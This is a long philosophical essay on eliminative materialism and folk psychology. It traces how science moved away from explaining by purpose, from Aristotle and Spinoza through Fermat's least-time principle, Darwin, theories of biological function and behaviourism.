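# Eliminative materialism: the Churchlands, the removal of purpose from science, and mental terms for humans and robots

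## Folk psychology, purposes and what it means to eliminate them

Eliminative materialism is the view in philosophy of mind that the everyday way of explaining what people do, by what they believe, want, fear and intend, is deeply mistaken, and that some or all of the mental states it refers to do not exist. Eliminativists expect neuroscience to replace it. The best-known eliminativists are Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argued for the view in the 1980s.

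In a loose sense, many philosophers have been eliminativists about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* (William Ramsey, last revised November 2024) mentions Holbach, who denied free will, and Hume, who arguably denied that there is a lasting self. Eliminative materialists, by contrast, doubt that we know what we are thinking, which even Descartes accepted when he set out to doubt nearly everything. A few extend the doubt to pain and to conscious experience generally, but most of the debate concerns belief and desire.

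### What one ordinary explanation contains

A friend might explain that a woman took an umbrella to work because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Nobody needs training to give or understand such an explanation. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining and predicting behaviour folk psychology.

The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a proposition. Different attitudes can share a proposition, so that a farmer may hope that it will rain while the woman fears that it will. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, compared these attitudes with the quantities of physics. Physicists describe a body with expressions such as "has a mass in kilograms of n", where a number fills the gap. Everyday speakers describe a person with expressions such as "believes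 that p", where a proposition fills the gap. Physical laws exploit relations between numbers: a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The laws of folk psychology exploit relations between propositions, such as entailment and inconsistency. Someone who fears that p wants it not to be the case that p. Someone who hopes that p, and then discovers that p, is pleased that p. Two more of Churchland's laws do the work in the umbrella case:

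- If x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then x believes that q, barring confusion, distraction and so on.
- If x desires that p, believes that if q then p, and is able to bring it about that q, then x brings it about that q, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies.

The woman believes that it will rain. She also believes, though her friend does not mention it, that if it rains, an umbrella will keep her dry. By the first law, she comes to believe that she will stay dry if she takes the umbrella. She wants to stay dry and the umbrella is within reach, so by the second law she takes it. If she had owned a good raincoat, or been late and flustered, the escape clauses would have applied. Churchland thought that folk psychology matched mathematical physics perfectly in structure, with propositions in place of numbers. That seems a little generous, since the law of acceleration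 is not stated with escape clauses like these. But his main point, that the laws could be wrong if the friend's answer rests on general laws about inner states, does not need a perfect match.

The woman's belief that it will rain has a causal role. Dark clouds or a forecast cause it, and together with her other beliefs and her desires, it makes her reach for the umbrella. The belief also has intentionality, which means that it is about something, and what it is about is its content. Intentionality is hard to fit into a physical world because a belief can be about something that never happens. If the day stays dry, her belief was false, yet it still made her reach for the umbrella. Ordinary physical traces of rain, such as puddles, can't be mistaken in this way. Churchland thought the difficulty was less serious than it seems. He argued that intentionality is a structural feature of the concepts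 of folk psychology, similar to the way physicists use numbers, and not a mystery of nature.

The friend's answer also names a purpose, which is to stay dry. An explanation of a thing or event by the end it serves is called a teleological explanation, and the traditional name for the end is the final cause. The difficulty with such explanations is that the dryness comes after the woman takes the umbrella, if it comes at all, and a later state that may never occur cannot cause an earlier movement. Folk psychology avoids this difficulty by appealing only to the woman's representation of the end. Before she moves, she already wants to stay dry and has a belief about how to do so, and this desire and belief cause her to take the umbrella.

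Purpose and belief are therefore linked, at least in human action. If nobody has ever had a belief or a desire, nobody has ever acted for an end in the ordinary sense. People also say the heart beats in order to move the blood, but they do not suppose the heart wants anything. That kind of purpose needs a different account, if it needs one at all.

Eliminativists usually treat folk psychology as a theory that posits beliefs and desires as unobserved entities. Philosophers call this view the theory-theory, and many who are sure that beliefs exist accept it too. Ramsey argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that eliminativism doesn't require it. People need only have a concept of belief that specifies what a state must be like to count as one, and it may turn out that nothing comes close to fitting it. He remarks that cherubs are presumably not part of any quasi-scientific theory,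 yet this gives nobody a reason to think that there might be cherubs. Showing that folk psychology is not a theory is therefore not enough to refute eliminativism.

In 1972, David Lewis proposed a way to make the test more exact. His method is to collect the platitudes of everyday psychology and replace every mental term in them with a variable. The result is roughly the claim that there are states x and y such that the sight of dark clouds tends to cause x, x and y together tend to cause people to pick up umbrellas, and so on for the rest of the platitudes. Beliefs and desires are whatever states of people more or less fill these roles, and if no states come close, there are no beliefs or desires. How closely a state must fit its role is a separate and hard question.

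### Light, demons and weeds

When scientists replace one theory with another, they may keep the old theory's objects or drop them. Steven Savitt drew this distinction in 1974 in terms of ontology, or what a theory takes to exist. In an ontologically conservative change, or reduction, the old objects have a place in the new theory. The standard example is light, which physicists came to identify with electromagnetic radiation. Their conception of light changed dramatically, but they never concluded that it didn't exist. In an ontologically radical change, or elimination, the old objects have no place in the new theory. For example, people once blamed bizarre behaviour on demons. Nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is enough like a malevolent spirit for anyone to call it a demon, so doctors concluded that demons had never existed.

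The two cases differ in whether anything remains for the old word to name, not in how much the theory changed. The theory of light changed enormously, but the word "light" still names something. A new theory may also keep some of the old objects, revise others and drop the rest. Revisionary materialism is the view that folk psychology will have this kind of mixed outcome. According to *Method Before Ontology* (Tümkaya, 2026), the Churchlands themselves prefer that name because "eliminative" suggests a final verdict on a process that is still under way.

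A weaker proposal, often given the same name, is that some mental categories cover real states but group them in ways that are not useful to psychologists. The category "weed" is similar. It covers real plants, but which plants count as weeds depends on what gardeners dislike, and the category cuts across the kinds that botanists recognise, so botanists have no use for it. Paul Griffiths has argued for this view of emotion, and Edouard Machery has argued for it of the notion of a concept. They accept that people get angry and store information about dogs, but they want psychologists to classify these states differently.

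Ramsey argued in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021) that this is category dissolution, not eliminativism. In the Stanford entry he adds the example of "consumption", a word that doctors no longer use, although it did refer to tuberculosis. Retiring a word or redrawing a category doesn't require denying that it ever referred to anything. Tümkaya replies that Ramsey has the order backwards. He reads the founders as saying that eliminative materialism was always a method for revising, replacing or retiring psychological categories under pressure from science, and that any claim about what exists came afterwards and depended on how the science turned out. On that reading, the weed cases would be examples of the method.

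Tümkaya may well be right about the history, but the difference still matters in the umbrella example. If belief is like a weed, the woman was in some real state that made her go back for the umbrella, and psychologists will one day classify that state more finely. If belief is like a demon, she was in no such state, and her friend's explanation was entirely false.

### Four forecasts about folk psychology

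Churchland proposed treating the main theories of mind and body as competing predictions about what will happen to folk psychology once neuroscience is complete.

Identity theorists hold that mental states are brain states. They expect folk psychology to reduce smoothly to a theory of the brain, with beliefs turning out to be brain states as light turned out to be electromagnetic waves. Dualists hold that the mind is non-physical. They expect no reduction, because they think folk psychology correctly describes a separate domain that no account of the brain will cover. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. They expect no reduction either, because quite different materials could be organised to fill the same role, and principles specific to one material would miss what the cases have in common. Eliminativists also expect no reduction,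 but because they think folk psychology is too confused and defective to be reduced.

Eliminativists agree with dualists that nobody will ever identify beliefs with brain states, and with identity theorists that there is nothing to the mind beyond what goes on in the brain. But dualists, identity theorists and functionalists all hold that the woman really believed it would rain, and only eliminativists deny it.

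Some critics say it is premature to predict that the correct theory of the mind will contain no beliefs, because that theory is still a long way off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a partial answer. Some philosophers require any theory of the mind to account for the mental states that common sense recognizes, and would refuse to take seriously a theory without beliefs. Someone who treats elimination as a live possibility will at least consider such a theory.

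### From Broad to Cornman

The idea behind eliminative materialism is older than the name. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, C. D. Broad (1925) set out to list every possible theory of mind and matter. According to an essay at Closer To Truth, a website on philosophy and science, he arrived at seventeen by asking what status mentality and materiality each have, such as being fundamental, emergent or reducible to something else. He also considered a "pure materialism" on which mental attributes apply to nothing in the world. He quickly rejected it because a person who wrongly thinks that there are minds is making a misjudgement, which is presumably a mental state. Critics have pressed versions of this objection ever since. Eliminativists reply that it assumes what is in dispute, that only a creature with beliefs can get something wrong.

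Wilfrid Sellars supplied the premise that later eliminativists needed. In his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" he suggested that people may inherit their concept of the mind from their culture as a primitive theory, and that they do not get it by observing their own inner lives. He told a myth about ancestors who could talk about one another's behaviour but had no concept of thoughts as inner episodes until a man called Jones introduced them to explain what people did. Sellars thought the resulting framework was broadly correct. Mitch Parsell, in *Sellars on thoughts and beliefs*, goes further and denies that Sellars took thoughts and beliefs to be theoretical at all. Others concluded, more radically, that if people acquired the framework as a theory, they could also give it up as false.

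In 1963, Paul Feyerabend argued that common-sense mental notions are essentially notions of something non-physical, so if any form of materialism is true, mental states as common sense understands them do not exist. He also warned that denying that folk psychology is a theory shields it from criticism and improvement.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine asked about mental states, "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He then wondered whether a materialist who talks this way is repudiating pain and anger or offering a theory of them, and he concluded that the distinction is unreal. His model was mathematics, where defining one sort of object in terms of another also makes the original redundant. We can say that the definition explains the old objects or that it removes them, and Quine thought it made no difference which.

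In 1965, Richard Rorty compared sensations with demons but also said that sensations are nothing but brain processes. His label for the position, the "disappearance form of the identity theory", has the same tension, since something identical with a brain process has not disappeared. James Cornman, a critic, coined the name "eliminative materialism" in 1968 while trying to work out what Rorty meant. He read Rorty as holding that "sensation" denotes brain states much as "Zeus's thunderbolts" denotes electrical discharges, which left it unclear how Rorty differed from an ordinary identity theorist. Cornman also objected that sensations are nothing like mythical beings, because people experience them directly and do not posit them to explain anything. Rorty adopted the name anyway and used it when he defended the view in 1970.

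"There are no mental states, just brain states" and "mental states are just brain states" are incompatible, though for some years they passed for the same doctrine. If the woman's belief is a state of her brain, and that brain state exists, then her belief exists. William Lycan and George Pappas made this point in 1972 and told eliminativists to choose between the two claims. Savitt's distinction gave eliminativists the terms for making that choice.

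The confusion was still natural, because under either doctrine people might stop using the old words and talk about neurons instead, so a listener could not tell from their speech which doctrine had turned out to be true. Feyerabend's assumption blurred the line further, since whether a discovery counts as elimination or reduction depends on what the everyday concept includes. If being non-physical is part of what "pain" means, a scientist who finds only brain states has found that there are no pains, but if the word leaves open what pains are made of, the same scientist has found out what they are.

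Tümkaya objects to calling any of this a confusion. He argues that Quine and Rorty saw the distinction but thought it unimportant. Rorty pointed out that people could in principle deny that there are tables and speak of clouds of molecules, but this would be a great nuisance, whereas demons were easy to give up. On this view, the two cases differ more in human convenience and habit than in the theories. This clears Quine and Rorty of carelessness. But if only convenience separates "there are no beliefs" from "beliefs are brain states", the eliminativist no longer says anything that an identity theorist needs to resist. Quine partly conceded this when he remarked that some readers might take comfort in the thought. Rorty eventually rejected both versions, writing in a passage from *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* that is the epigraph to the essay *After Metaphysics* that "they should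 both be abandoned", together with the notion of mind–body identity itself.

Rorty and Cornman had argued mostly about sensations. In 1981 Churchland wrote that sensations and raw feelings were ceasing to be the main obstacle for materialists, and that their opponents now relied on propositional attitudes, which they thought no materialist could reduce or do without. This shift helped the eliminativist. Cornman's objection that people experience sensations directly is hard to dismiss for a toothache, but it has less force for a belief about the weather, which a person can hold all morning without feeling anything in particular.

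## How natural science stopped explaining by purpose

Natural philosophers once explained rain, light, the motions of the planets and the beating of the heart by their purposes. Physicists no longer do this, and biologists who write "in order to" often add that they don't mean it in the old sense. This history is a useful precedent for the dispute about beliefs. Science may have rejected purposes in nature, as it rejected demons, or it may have kept them and explained them in other terms, as it did with light.

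### Aristotle on rain and teeth

In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause, or four ways of answering the question why, which later writers named material, formal, efficient and final. Bronze is a material cause of a statue because the statue consists of it. The ratio 2:1 is a formal cause of the octave because it defines what an octave is. A father is an efficient cause of his child because the change began with him. Health is a final cause of a man's walking because "to be healthy" answers the question of why he is walking. The same thing can have more than one kind of cause, as a statue has both the bronze and the sculptor's art.

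Hardly anyone doubts that a walk can have a purpose, but it is harder to say whether anything in nature does. Aristotle stated the case against it well. Rain does not fall to make the corn grow. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and comes down, and the corn grows as a result. If the rain spoils a crop on the threshing floor, nobody supposes that it fell for that purpose. Perhaps front teeth likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity, and their usefulness is a coincidence. Empedocles, a philosopher of the previous century, had imagined animals with all sorts of combinations of parts, including oxen with human faces. Those whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the others died out.

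Aristotle rejected this view with a short argument:

- Whatever happens in nature happens either by coincidence or for an end.
- Teeth, like other natural things, come up in the same way always or nearly always.
- Nothing that happens by coincidence happens always or nearly always. People put frequent rain in summer down to chance, but not frequent rain in winter.
- So teeth come up for an end.

The first premise is the weak one. The rain in the objection fell of necessity, and it could do so every winter without serving a purpose. If the argument works for teeth, it seems to work for winter rain too, and scholars still disagree about whether Aristotle accepted that. He had a better argument available, which is that necessity might explain why front teeth are always sharp but not why they are so regularly the teeth the animal needs. Empedocles could explain why the first survivors were well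 built but not why their young had the same teeth, and Aristotle objected that on such a view anything might grow from any seed.

These ends don't require a mind, since a spider makes its web without deliberating and a plant sends its roots down for nourishment. Something can also fail to reach its end, as when a doctor pours out the wrong dose. Aristotle thought that nature fails in the same way when it produces monstrous births. Such failures have proved hard to account for without purposes, because one still has to explain what is wrong with a heart that doesn't pump.

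According to *Final Causes and the Clockwork Universe*, Aristotle's ends did not require a mind, but medieval Christians and Renaissance Neoplatonists turned them into ideas in the mind of a divine craftsman. Seventeenth-century critics of final causes were therefore arguing largely about what God intended.

### Bacon, Descartes and Spinoza

In *De Augmentis* (1623), Francis Bacon assigned final causes, or purposes, to metaphysics and objected that philosophers kept looking for them in physics. They said that eyelashes are a hedge around the sight, or that clouds form in order to water the earth, and then stopped looking for the physical cause. Bacon compared such answers to remoras, fish that supposedly clung to ships and slowed them down. His own physical explanation of eyelashes was that hair tends to grow around moist openings. This explanation was also weak, but people could test it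 by looking at other moist openings.

Bacon did not think final causes were unreal. He called the two explanations of eyelashes perfectly compatible, since one declares an intention and the other only a consequence. His best-known remark is that the search for final causes, "like a virgin consecrated to God produces nothing". He made it while sorting branches of inquiry by the practical arts they lead to. Knowledge of physical causes leads to mechanics, but knowing what eyelashes are for helps no one make anything. The historian Lucas Mix, quoted in Science-Education-Research's *final causes are like virgins consecrated to God*, thinks Bacon probably meant the comparison as a compliment to abstract knowledge. Darwin and T. H. Huxley later spoke of "barren virgins" to dismiss final causes as pointless.

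René Descartes objected that people cannot find out God's purposes. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he told philosophers to look for the efficient causes of created things, not their final causes, because "we ought not to presume so far" as to think that we share in God's counsels. The French version goes further, rejecting the search for final causes entirely. Descartes's objection is about human knowledge, so it is compatible with a world full of divine purposes.

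Baruch Spinoza denied that there were any such purposes. He argued in the *Ethics* (1677) that people believe in them because they are born ignorant of the causes of things and are conscious of wanting what is useful to them. They therefore explain their own actions by ends and explain everything else the same way. They find eyes useful for seeing and the sea useful for breeding fish, and conclude that someone must have arranged these things for their benefit. They attribute storms and diseases to the anger of the gods.

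Spinoza also attacked the reasoning behind final causes. Suppose a stone falls from a roof and kills a man. A believer in final causes says it fell in order to kill him, since so many circumstances could hardly have come together by chance. Someone replies that the wind was blowing and the man was on his way to visit a friend. The believer then asks why the wind was blowing just then and why the friend had invited him that day, and keeps asking until the other person takes refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza called the sanctuary of ignorance. Spinoza added that explaining by final causes reverses the order of nature, because it treats an effect as a cause, and that a God who acts for an end must lack something he wants.

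Spinoza's psychological story doesn't prove that nature has no purposes, because people can reach a true belief for bad reasons. His example of the falling stone is a stronger objection. It shows that anyone can find an astonishing coincidence behind almost any event by listing enough of its circumstances. Eyes are harder to dismiss this way, because they suit seeing in animal after animal. Spinoza also assumed that people themselves act for ends, and his explanation of their mistake about nature depends on this. Psychologists later tried to remove purpose from the explanation of human behaviour too.

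### Purposes moved into God's design

McDonough (2020), in *Not Dead Yet*, argues that these objections persuaded few people at the time and that most natural philosophers remained committed to purposes. His best evidence against Bacon is William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood, published in 1628.

Followers of the ancient physician Galen thought that valves in the veins stopped blood from pooling in the lower body. Harvey noticed that the valves in the jugular veins of a standing person point downwards, so they could not be there to resist gravity. In general, the valves let blood flow towards the heart and block it in the other direction. He also estimated that if the heart sends out only one dram of blood at each beat and beats more than a thousand times in half an hour, it pumps more blood in that time than the whole body contains. A thousand drams is a little under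 four litres, and the heart actually pumps far more than that in half an hour. Galen's theory required the body to make and consume blood at that rate, which it could not do, so the same blood must be going round.

Harvey assumed that the valves had a use, and he decided where to look by asking what it was. His answer was right, so Bacon was wrong if he meant that questions about purpose can never lead to discoveries. But the evidence for circulation consists of the direction of the valves, the quantity of blood and the results of dissection, and none of it depends on anyone having intended the valves to do anything.

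Boyle, in *A disquisition about the final causes of natural things* (1688), defended final causes on principle. He opposed both the Epicureans, who thought that the world came about by chance and so had no purposes, and the Cartesians, who thought it presumptuous to look for them. As McDonough explains, Boyle separated two kinds of inference. One, which he called physical reasoning, is to infer the nature of a part from its use. Christoph Scheiner, for example, argued that the lens could not be the seat of vision because it lacked features needed for the task, most of which the retina had. The other, metaphysical reasoning, is to infer the intentions of a part's maker from the part's fitness. Boyle's favourite example was the eye, which is so well adapted to seeing and so little use for anything else that he doubted any thoughtful person could deny it was meant for sight.

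The first kind of inference does not depend on the second. Scheiner's conclusion about the lens needs only the premise that the eye works by means of parts suited to the job. Boyle cared more about the second kind, which assumed that only an intelligent maker could produce so good a fit.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that every particular event in the world of bodies has a mechanical explanation, but that the laws of mechanics are as they are because God chose the best ones. On this view, a physicist could explain every collision without mentioning a purpose, but would still need one to explain why collisions follow those laws. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" later, in 1728, as Detlefsen notes.

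Historians have therefore revised the view that the new science simply abolished purposes. Margaret Osler argued that natural philosophers moved purposes from the natures of things to the plans of a God who made nature as an artisan makes a machine. Riskin, in *The Restless Clock*, connects mechanism with the argument from design. If the parts of nature are passive, something outside must have arranged them. In an excerpt published by the University of Chicago Press, she writes that banishing agency from nature gave God a monopoly on it. She also follows a line of dissenters who wanted to put agency back into living things. If Osler and Riskin are right, final causes left physics early but remained in theology, and biologists could keep relying on God's purposes until they had another explanation of why organs suit their uses.

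### A ray of light entering water

In the seventeenth century Willebrord Snell found the rule for how much light bends when it passes from air into water, and Descartes published a version of it. Pierre de Fermat then derived the rule from the assumption that light takes the quickest path between two points. That sounds like an explanation by purpose, as if light were trying to save time, and Leibniz cited least-path principles in optics as evidence that final causes were useful in physics.

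Let A be a point in the air at height a above the surface, and B a point in the water at depth b. The horizontal distance between them is d. Suppose that the light crosses the surface at a distance x from the spot directly below A. If it travels at speed v₁ in air and v₂ in water, the whole journey takes

T(x) = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂.

At the quickest crossing point, a tiny change in x makes no difference to T, so the derivative of T is zero:

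x/(v₁√(a² + x²)) = (d − x)/(v₂√(b² + (d − x)²)).

Now let θ₁ be the angle between the ray in air and a line perpendicular to the surface, and θ₂ the corresponding angle in water. The fraction x/√(a² + x²) is the sine of θ₁, and (d − x)/√(b² + (d − x)²) is the sine of θ₂. The condition becomes

sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂,

which is Snell's law.

Light travels about 1.33 times as fast in air as in water. For a ray that reaches the surface at 45 degrees, sin θ₂ is 0.707/1.33, or about 0.532, so the ray continues at about 32 degrees. If A is one metre above the surface and B is one metre below it, the light enters the water one metre along from A and reaches B after about 9.96 nanoseconds. The straight line from A to B is more than a centimetre shorter but would take 10.02 nanoseconds, because more of it lies in the water. A path that entered the water 20 centimetres further along would take 10.04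 nanoseconds.

Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, objected in 1662 to Fermat's principle that light takes the path of least time. He argued that nature acts without foreknowledge or choice, whereas a ray at the surface would need to know where it was going before it could turn the right way. This is a good objection if least time is supposed to be why light turns, but Christiaan Huygens showed in 1690 that light need not turn for that reason.

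Huygens treated light as a wave. Suppose a flat wavefront reaches the water at a slant, so that one edge enters first. In the time t that the other edge takes to reach the water, it travels v₁t through air while the first edge travels only v₂t through water, so the front turns. If L is the length of surface between the two points where the edges enter, then sin θ₁ = v₁t/L and sin θ₂ = v₂t/L. Dividing one equation by the other gives Snell's law again. Each step uses only the wave's speed where it already is, so the derivation does not need point B.

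The wave theory also explains why light usually follows the quickest path. Waves that travel to B by routes very close to the quickest one take almost the same time, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another. Waves that arrive by other routes are out of step with their neighbours and largely cancel out. Waves also reinforce one another around a path that takes longer than its neighbours, and light does follow such a path with some curved mirrors. "Least time" is therefore not quite the right rule, and a designer who wanted to save time would not have made light behave this way.

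No part of the light behaves as if it were trying to reach B, either. If someone puts a tilted pane of glass in a ray's path, the ray shifts sideways and misses B. Another ray, which left A at a slightly different angle, may now reach B, but neither ray has corrected its course.

In the eighteenth century, Pierre Maupertuis and Leonhard Euler similarly tried to build purpose into the rest of physics. Maupertuis scorned the usual arguments from design. Newton had been impressed that all six known planets move in nearly the same plane, and Maupertuis put the odds against this happening by chance at 1,419,856 to 1. But he pointed out that the odds mean nothing until someone knows what physical cause set the planets moving, since that cause might make the arrangement likely or even inevitable. He then offered his own principle of least action, which holds that a quantity called action is as small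 as possible in every change of motion, and he took this as a sign of a wise creator. McDonough reports that Euler concluded that final causes explain every effect in the universe as satisfactorily as efficient causes do.

Euler was right that the two kinds of calculation agree. In the cases they both cover, a physicist can derive the step-by-step equations of motion from the principle of least action. But this agreement counts against treating the principle as evidence of purpose, because a world where each thing responds only to its immediate surroundings would obey it too. Physicists still use the principle constantly, but without the idea that nature has a purpose. Nothing in modern optics is enough like the aim of saving time to be called that.

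### From Kant's blade of grass to Darwin

Living things were harder to explain without purpose. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared a tree with a watch. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, and a broken watch does not repair itself. The leaves of a tree feed the trunk that bears them, and a tree grows, heals and produces other trees. Its parts exist both for the sake of one another and by means of one another. Kant thought that people cannot make sense of such a thing without treating it as organised for an end, but he denied that this gives them knowledge of a real end in nature or of a designer. He treated the idea of purpose as a guide for investigators, who should go on looking for mechanical causes as far as they can. Still, he said it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass without appealing to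 intention.

Darwin came closer to explaining living things without purpose than Kant expected. Maupertuis had speculated, much as Empedocles had, that chance produced countless animals and that those without mouths or reproductive organs died out. Darwin added inheritance and small differences in reproduction, repeated over a very long time. Suppose that some animals have slightly sharper front teeth than others, that sharper teeth help them eat better and so leave more young, and that the young take after their parents. Sharp front teeth will then become common, and further small improvements can build on them.

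This is the possibility that Aristotle's first premise left out. Teeth grow in the same useful way in each generation because the young inherit the means of growing them, and they inherit those means because such teeth were useful to their ancestors. The match between teeth and eating is therefore neither coincidental nor intended. In a note added to later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin quoted the passage about rain and teeth as a faint anticipation of natural selection. He apparently did not realise that Aristotle had stated the view in order to reject it.

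Selection also removed the premise behind Boyle's inference from the eye to its maker, which was that only intelligence could produce a well-adapted eye. It does not prove that there is no maker. Darwin's readers disagreed about whether this ended purpose in biology. The American botanist Asa Gray praised him in 1874 for bringing teleology back into natural science, and Darwin wrote to Gray that the remark pleased him.

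The one remaining rival was vitalism, the view that living things contain something beyond physics and chemistry that guides them. In the early 1890s Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a young sea urchin embryo. He expected each cell to grow into half a larva, but each grew into a smaller whole one. Driesch concluded that no machine could do this, since half a machine doesn't rebuild itself into a whole. He attributed the result to a non-material agent that he called entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle.

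Driesch could never say how entelechy acted on matter or what it would do next, whereas chemists and embryologists kept finding mechanisms. In 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with juice pressed from yeast, although many had thought fermentation needed living cells. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold grafted a small piece of one newt embryo onto another, and the host's surrounding tissue helped form a second body. Cells evidently take their roles partly from their neighbours' signals, so separated cells can take up new roles. Biologists kept Driesch's experiment but eliminated entelechy from their explanations, as clearly as demons had been eliminated.

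### What the heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Biologists say that pumping is its function and the sound is a side effect. They do not believe in final causes, so philosophers have tried to explain what else distinguishes a function from a side effect.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Pumping is the heart's function because it results from having a heart and explains why hearts are there. Hearts also make a sound, but the sound doesn't explain why there are hearts. Christopher Boorse objected with a story about a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas. The gas knocks him out before he can mend it, so the leak continues. Knocking him out is an effect of the leak that explains why it is still there, yet nobody would say that this is the leak's function.

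Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this result by requiring a history of selection. On their account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, called its selected effect. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than those whose hearts pumped badly, and the descendants inherited similar hearts. The leak has no ancestors, so it has no such function. The account also doesn't require a future state to cause an earlier one, because the pumping that explains today's hearts happened in the past.

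It also allows for failure. A heart that has stopped pumping still belongs to a line of hearts that spread because they pumped, so it has a function that it isn't performing. Paul Davies objects that selection favoured hearts that could pump, and a heart that can't pump is not one of those, so it does not have their function. Millikan and Neander can reply that biologists classify organs by descent, and a diseased heart comes from the same ancestors as a healthy one. That seems right, and doctors classify it the same way when they call it a failing heart.

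A more common complaint is that Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin explained selection. Neander answers that people can recognise something before they know its underlying nature, as they recognised water before chemists found out what it was made of. The complaint is stronger in anatomy and physiology, where researchers still routinely assign functions without investigating how a trait evolved.

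Robert Cummins's 1975 account fits their practice better. He began with a capacity of a larger system, such as the body's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen, and asked how the parts contribute to it. The heart contributes by pumping, so pumping is its function within that analysis. The sound it makes contributes nothing to the supply of oxygen. But if the system consists of a patient, a doctor and a stethoscope, and the capacity is diagnosis, the sound also has a function.

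On Cummins's account, functions depend partly on what an investigator wants to explain. The heart also contributes to a person's weight, and a tumour's blood vessels contribute to its capacity to grow. Cummins could count these contributions as functions, but many biologists would prefer to say that the vessels are not doing what they are for. His analysis alone also gives no reason to call a stopped heart defective rather than say that it now contributes nothing. He thought this was right, because he saw explaining an organ's presence by its function as a relic of the old teleology.

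Peter Godfrey-Smith and others have concluded that biologists use both notions. Selected effects explain why animals have hearts, while Cummins's analysis explains how a heart keeps an animal alive, even if the animal's ancestry is unknown.

Whether biologists eliminated purpose or reduced it therefore depends on which part of the old idea we mean. They eliminated entelechy and the designer's intention as an explanation of organs. But they kept the claim that hearts are there because they pump, and they can now say what makes it true and why a diseased heart counts as failing at something. On the selected-effects account, this is a reduction, and a fairly conservative one from Aristotle's point of view, since he didn't think ends required a mind. Cummins's followers would see a more radical change, because they keep the word "function" but no longer use it to explain why an organ is there.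 Philosophers who accept the selected-effects account have also applied it to the content of thoughts, which raises difficulties of its own.

### The new dispute about organisms as agents

Some biologists and philosophers think purpose in organisms cannot be fully reduced to past selection. Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh argued in 2022 that organisms are agents, meaning they actively respond to their conditions in ways that keep them alive and working. For example, a plant in shade may grow larger and thinner leaves than its genetic twin in full sun. The three think biologists cannot fully understand such responses from genes and mechanisms alone, and that agency helps explain how organisms evolve.

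Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, speaks more freely of goals. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported on tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial parts were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, many of these parts moved by unusual routes to roughly normal positions. If each part had moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the faces would have stayed scrambled. Levin describes the tissue as working towards a target shape and correcting its errors. In *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* (2025), Léo Pio-Lopez, Benedikt Hartl and Levin extended the idea to ageing. They simulated cells that evolved to build a body, and found that the body could deteriorate once complete, even without accumulated damage. They suggest that the cells had reached their goal and had no further goal of maintaining the body.

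James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue against the whole approach in *Biological Agency* (2025). They argue that feedback mechanisms, which evolved by natural selection, explain the phenomena better, and that there is no evidence that talk of agency has advanced experimental research. The ageing result fits their view quite well, since a critic can say that selection in the simulation rewarded building a body and did not produce the means of maintaining one.

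The tadpoles are a better case for Levin, since the idea of a target shape suggests an obvious experiment: disturb the starting arrangement and see whether the animal still develops the same shape. DiFrisco and Gawne may underrate how useful such ideas are. But Harvey got the same kind of help from asking what valves were for, and his answer required only valves, blood and a pump. If cells detect that a jaw is out of position and move it until the signal stops, a biologist can call the final position a goal and still describe the mechanism completely. Defenders of the stronger claim, that agency explains something mechanism and selection cannot, would need a case where the animal does what only the agential description predicts.

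## Behaviourism and cybernetics on purpose in behaviour

Decades before the dispute about tadpoles, American psychologists argued over whether a rat runs through a maze because it expects food at the end. Behaviourists wanted to explain what rats do, and eventually what people do, without referring to expectations or purposes, much as physicists explain the fall of a stone. In 1943, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, instead kept the concept of purpose and defined it so that it applied to a target-seeking torpedo.

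### Watson and Skinner

Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, set psychologists the goal of predicting and controlling behaviour. Many of his colleagues relied on introspection, in which trained observers report on their own experience. Watson complained that when these reports conflicted, psychologists blamed the observer, whereas chemists would have blamed the experiment. He saw no dividing line between people and animals and proposed to study both by what they do, since rats can't report on their experience. He thought psychologists could do without words such as "consciousness" and "mind".

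This is mainly a rule about method, and it doesn't imply that the woman who took her umbrella had no belief about the rain. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, argued that such a belief would explain nothing anyway. He compared mental explanations with an old idea about falling bodies, that they speed up because they grow more jubilant as they near home. Physicists made no progress by studying the jubilance, he wrote in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation has reproduced, and psychologists don't need to find out what purposes and intentions really are. (Aristotle did think that a stone moves towards its natural place, but not that it is pleased to get there.)

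The comparison works only if beliefs and purposes are as useless as the stone's jubilance. Skinner argued that they are. On his view, we infer a man's philosophy from his actions, so it can't explain them until something else explains it. This seems too strict. Physicists inferred electrons from their effects, but electrons still explain those effects because physicists can also use them to predict others. The woman's belief that it will rain likewise explains more than the umbrella, since it also gives her friend reason to expect her to bring in the washing. We can't use jubilance to predict anything beyond the acceleration it was invented to explain.

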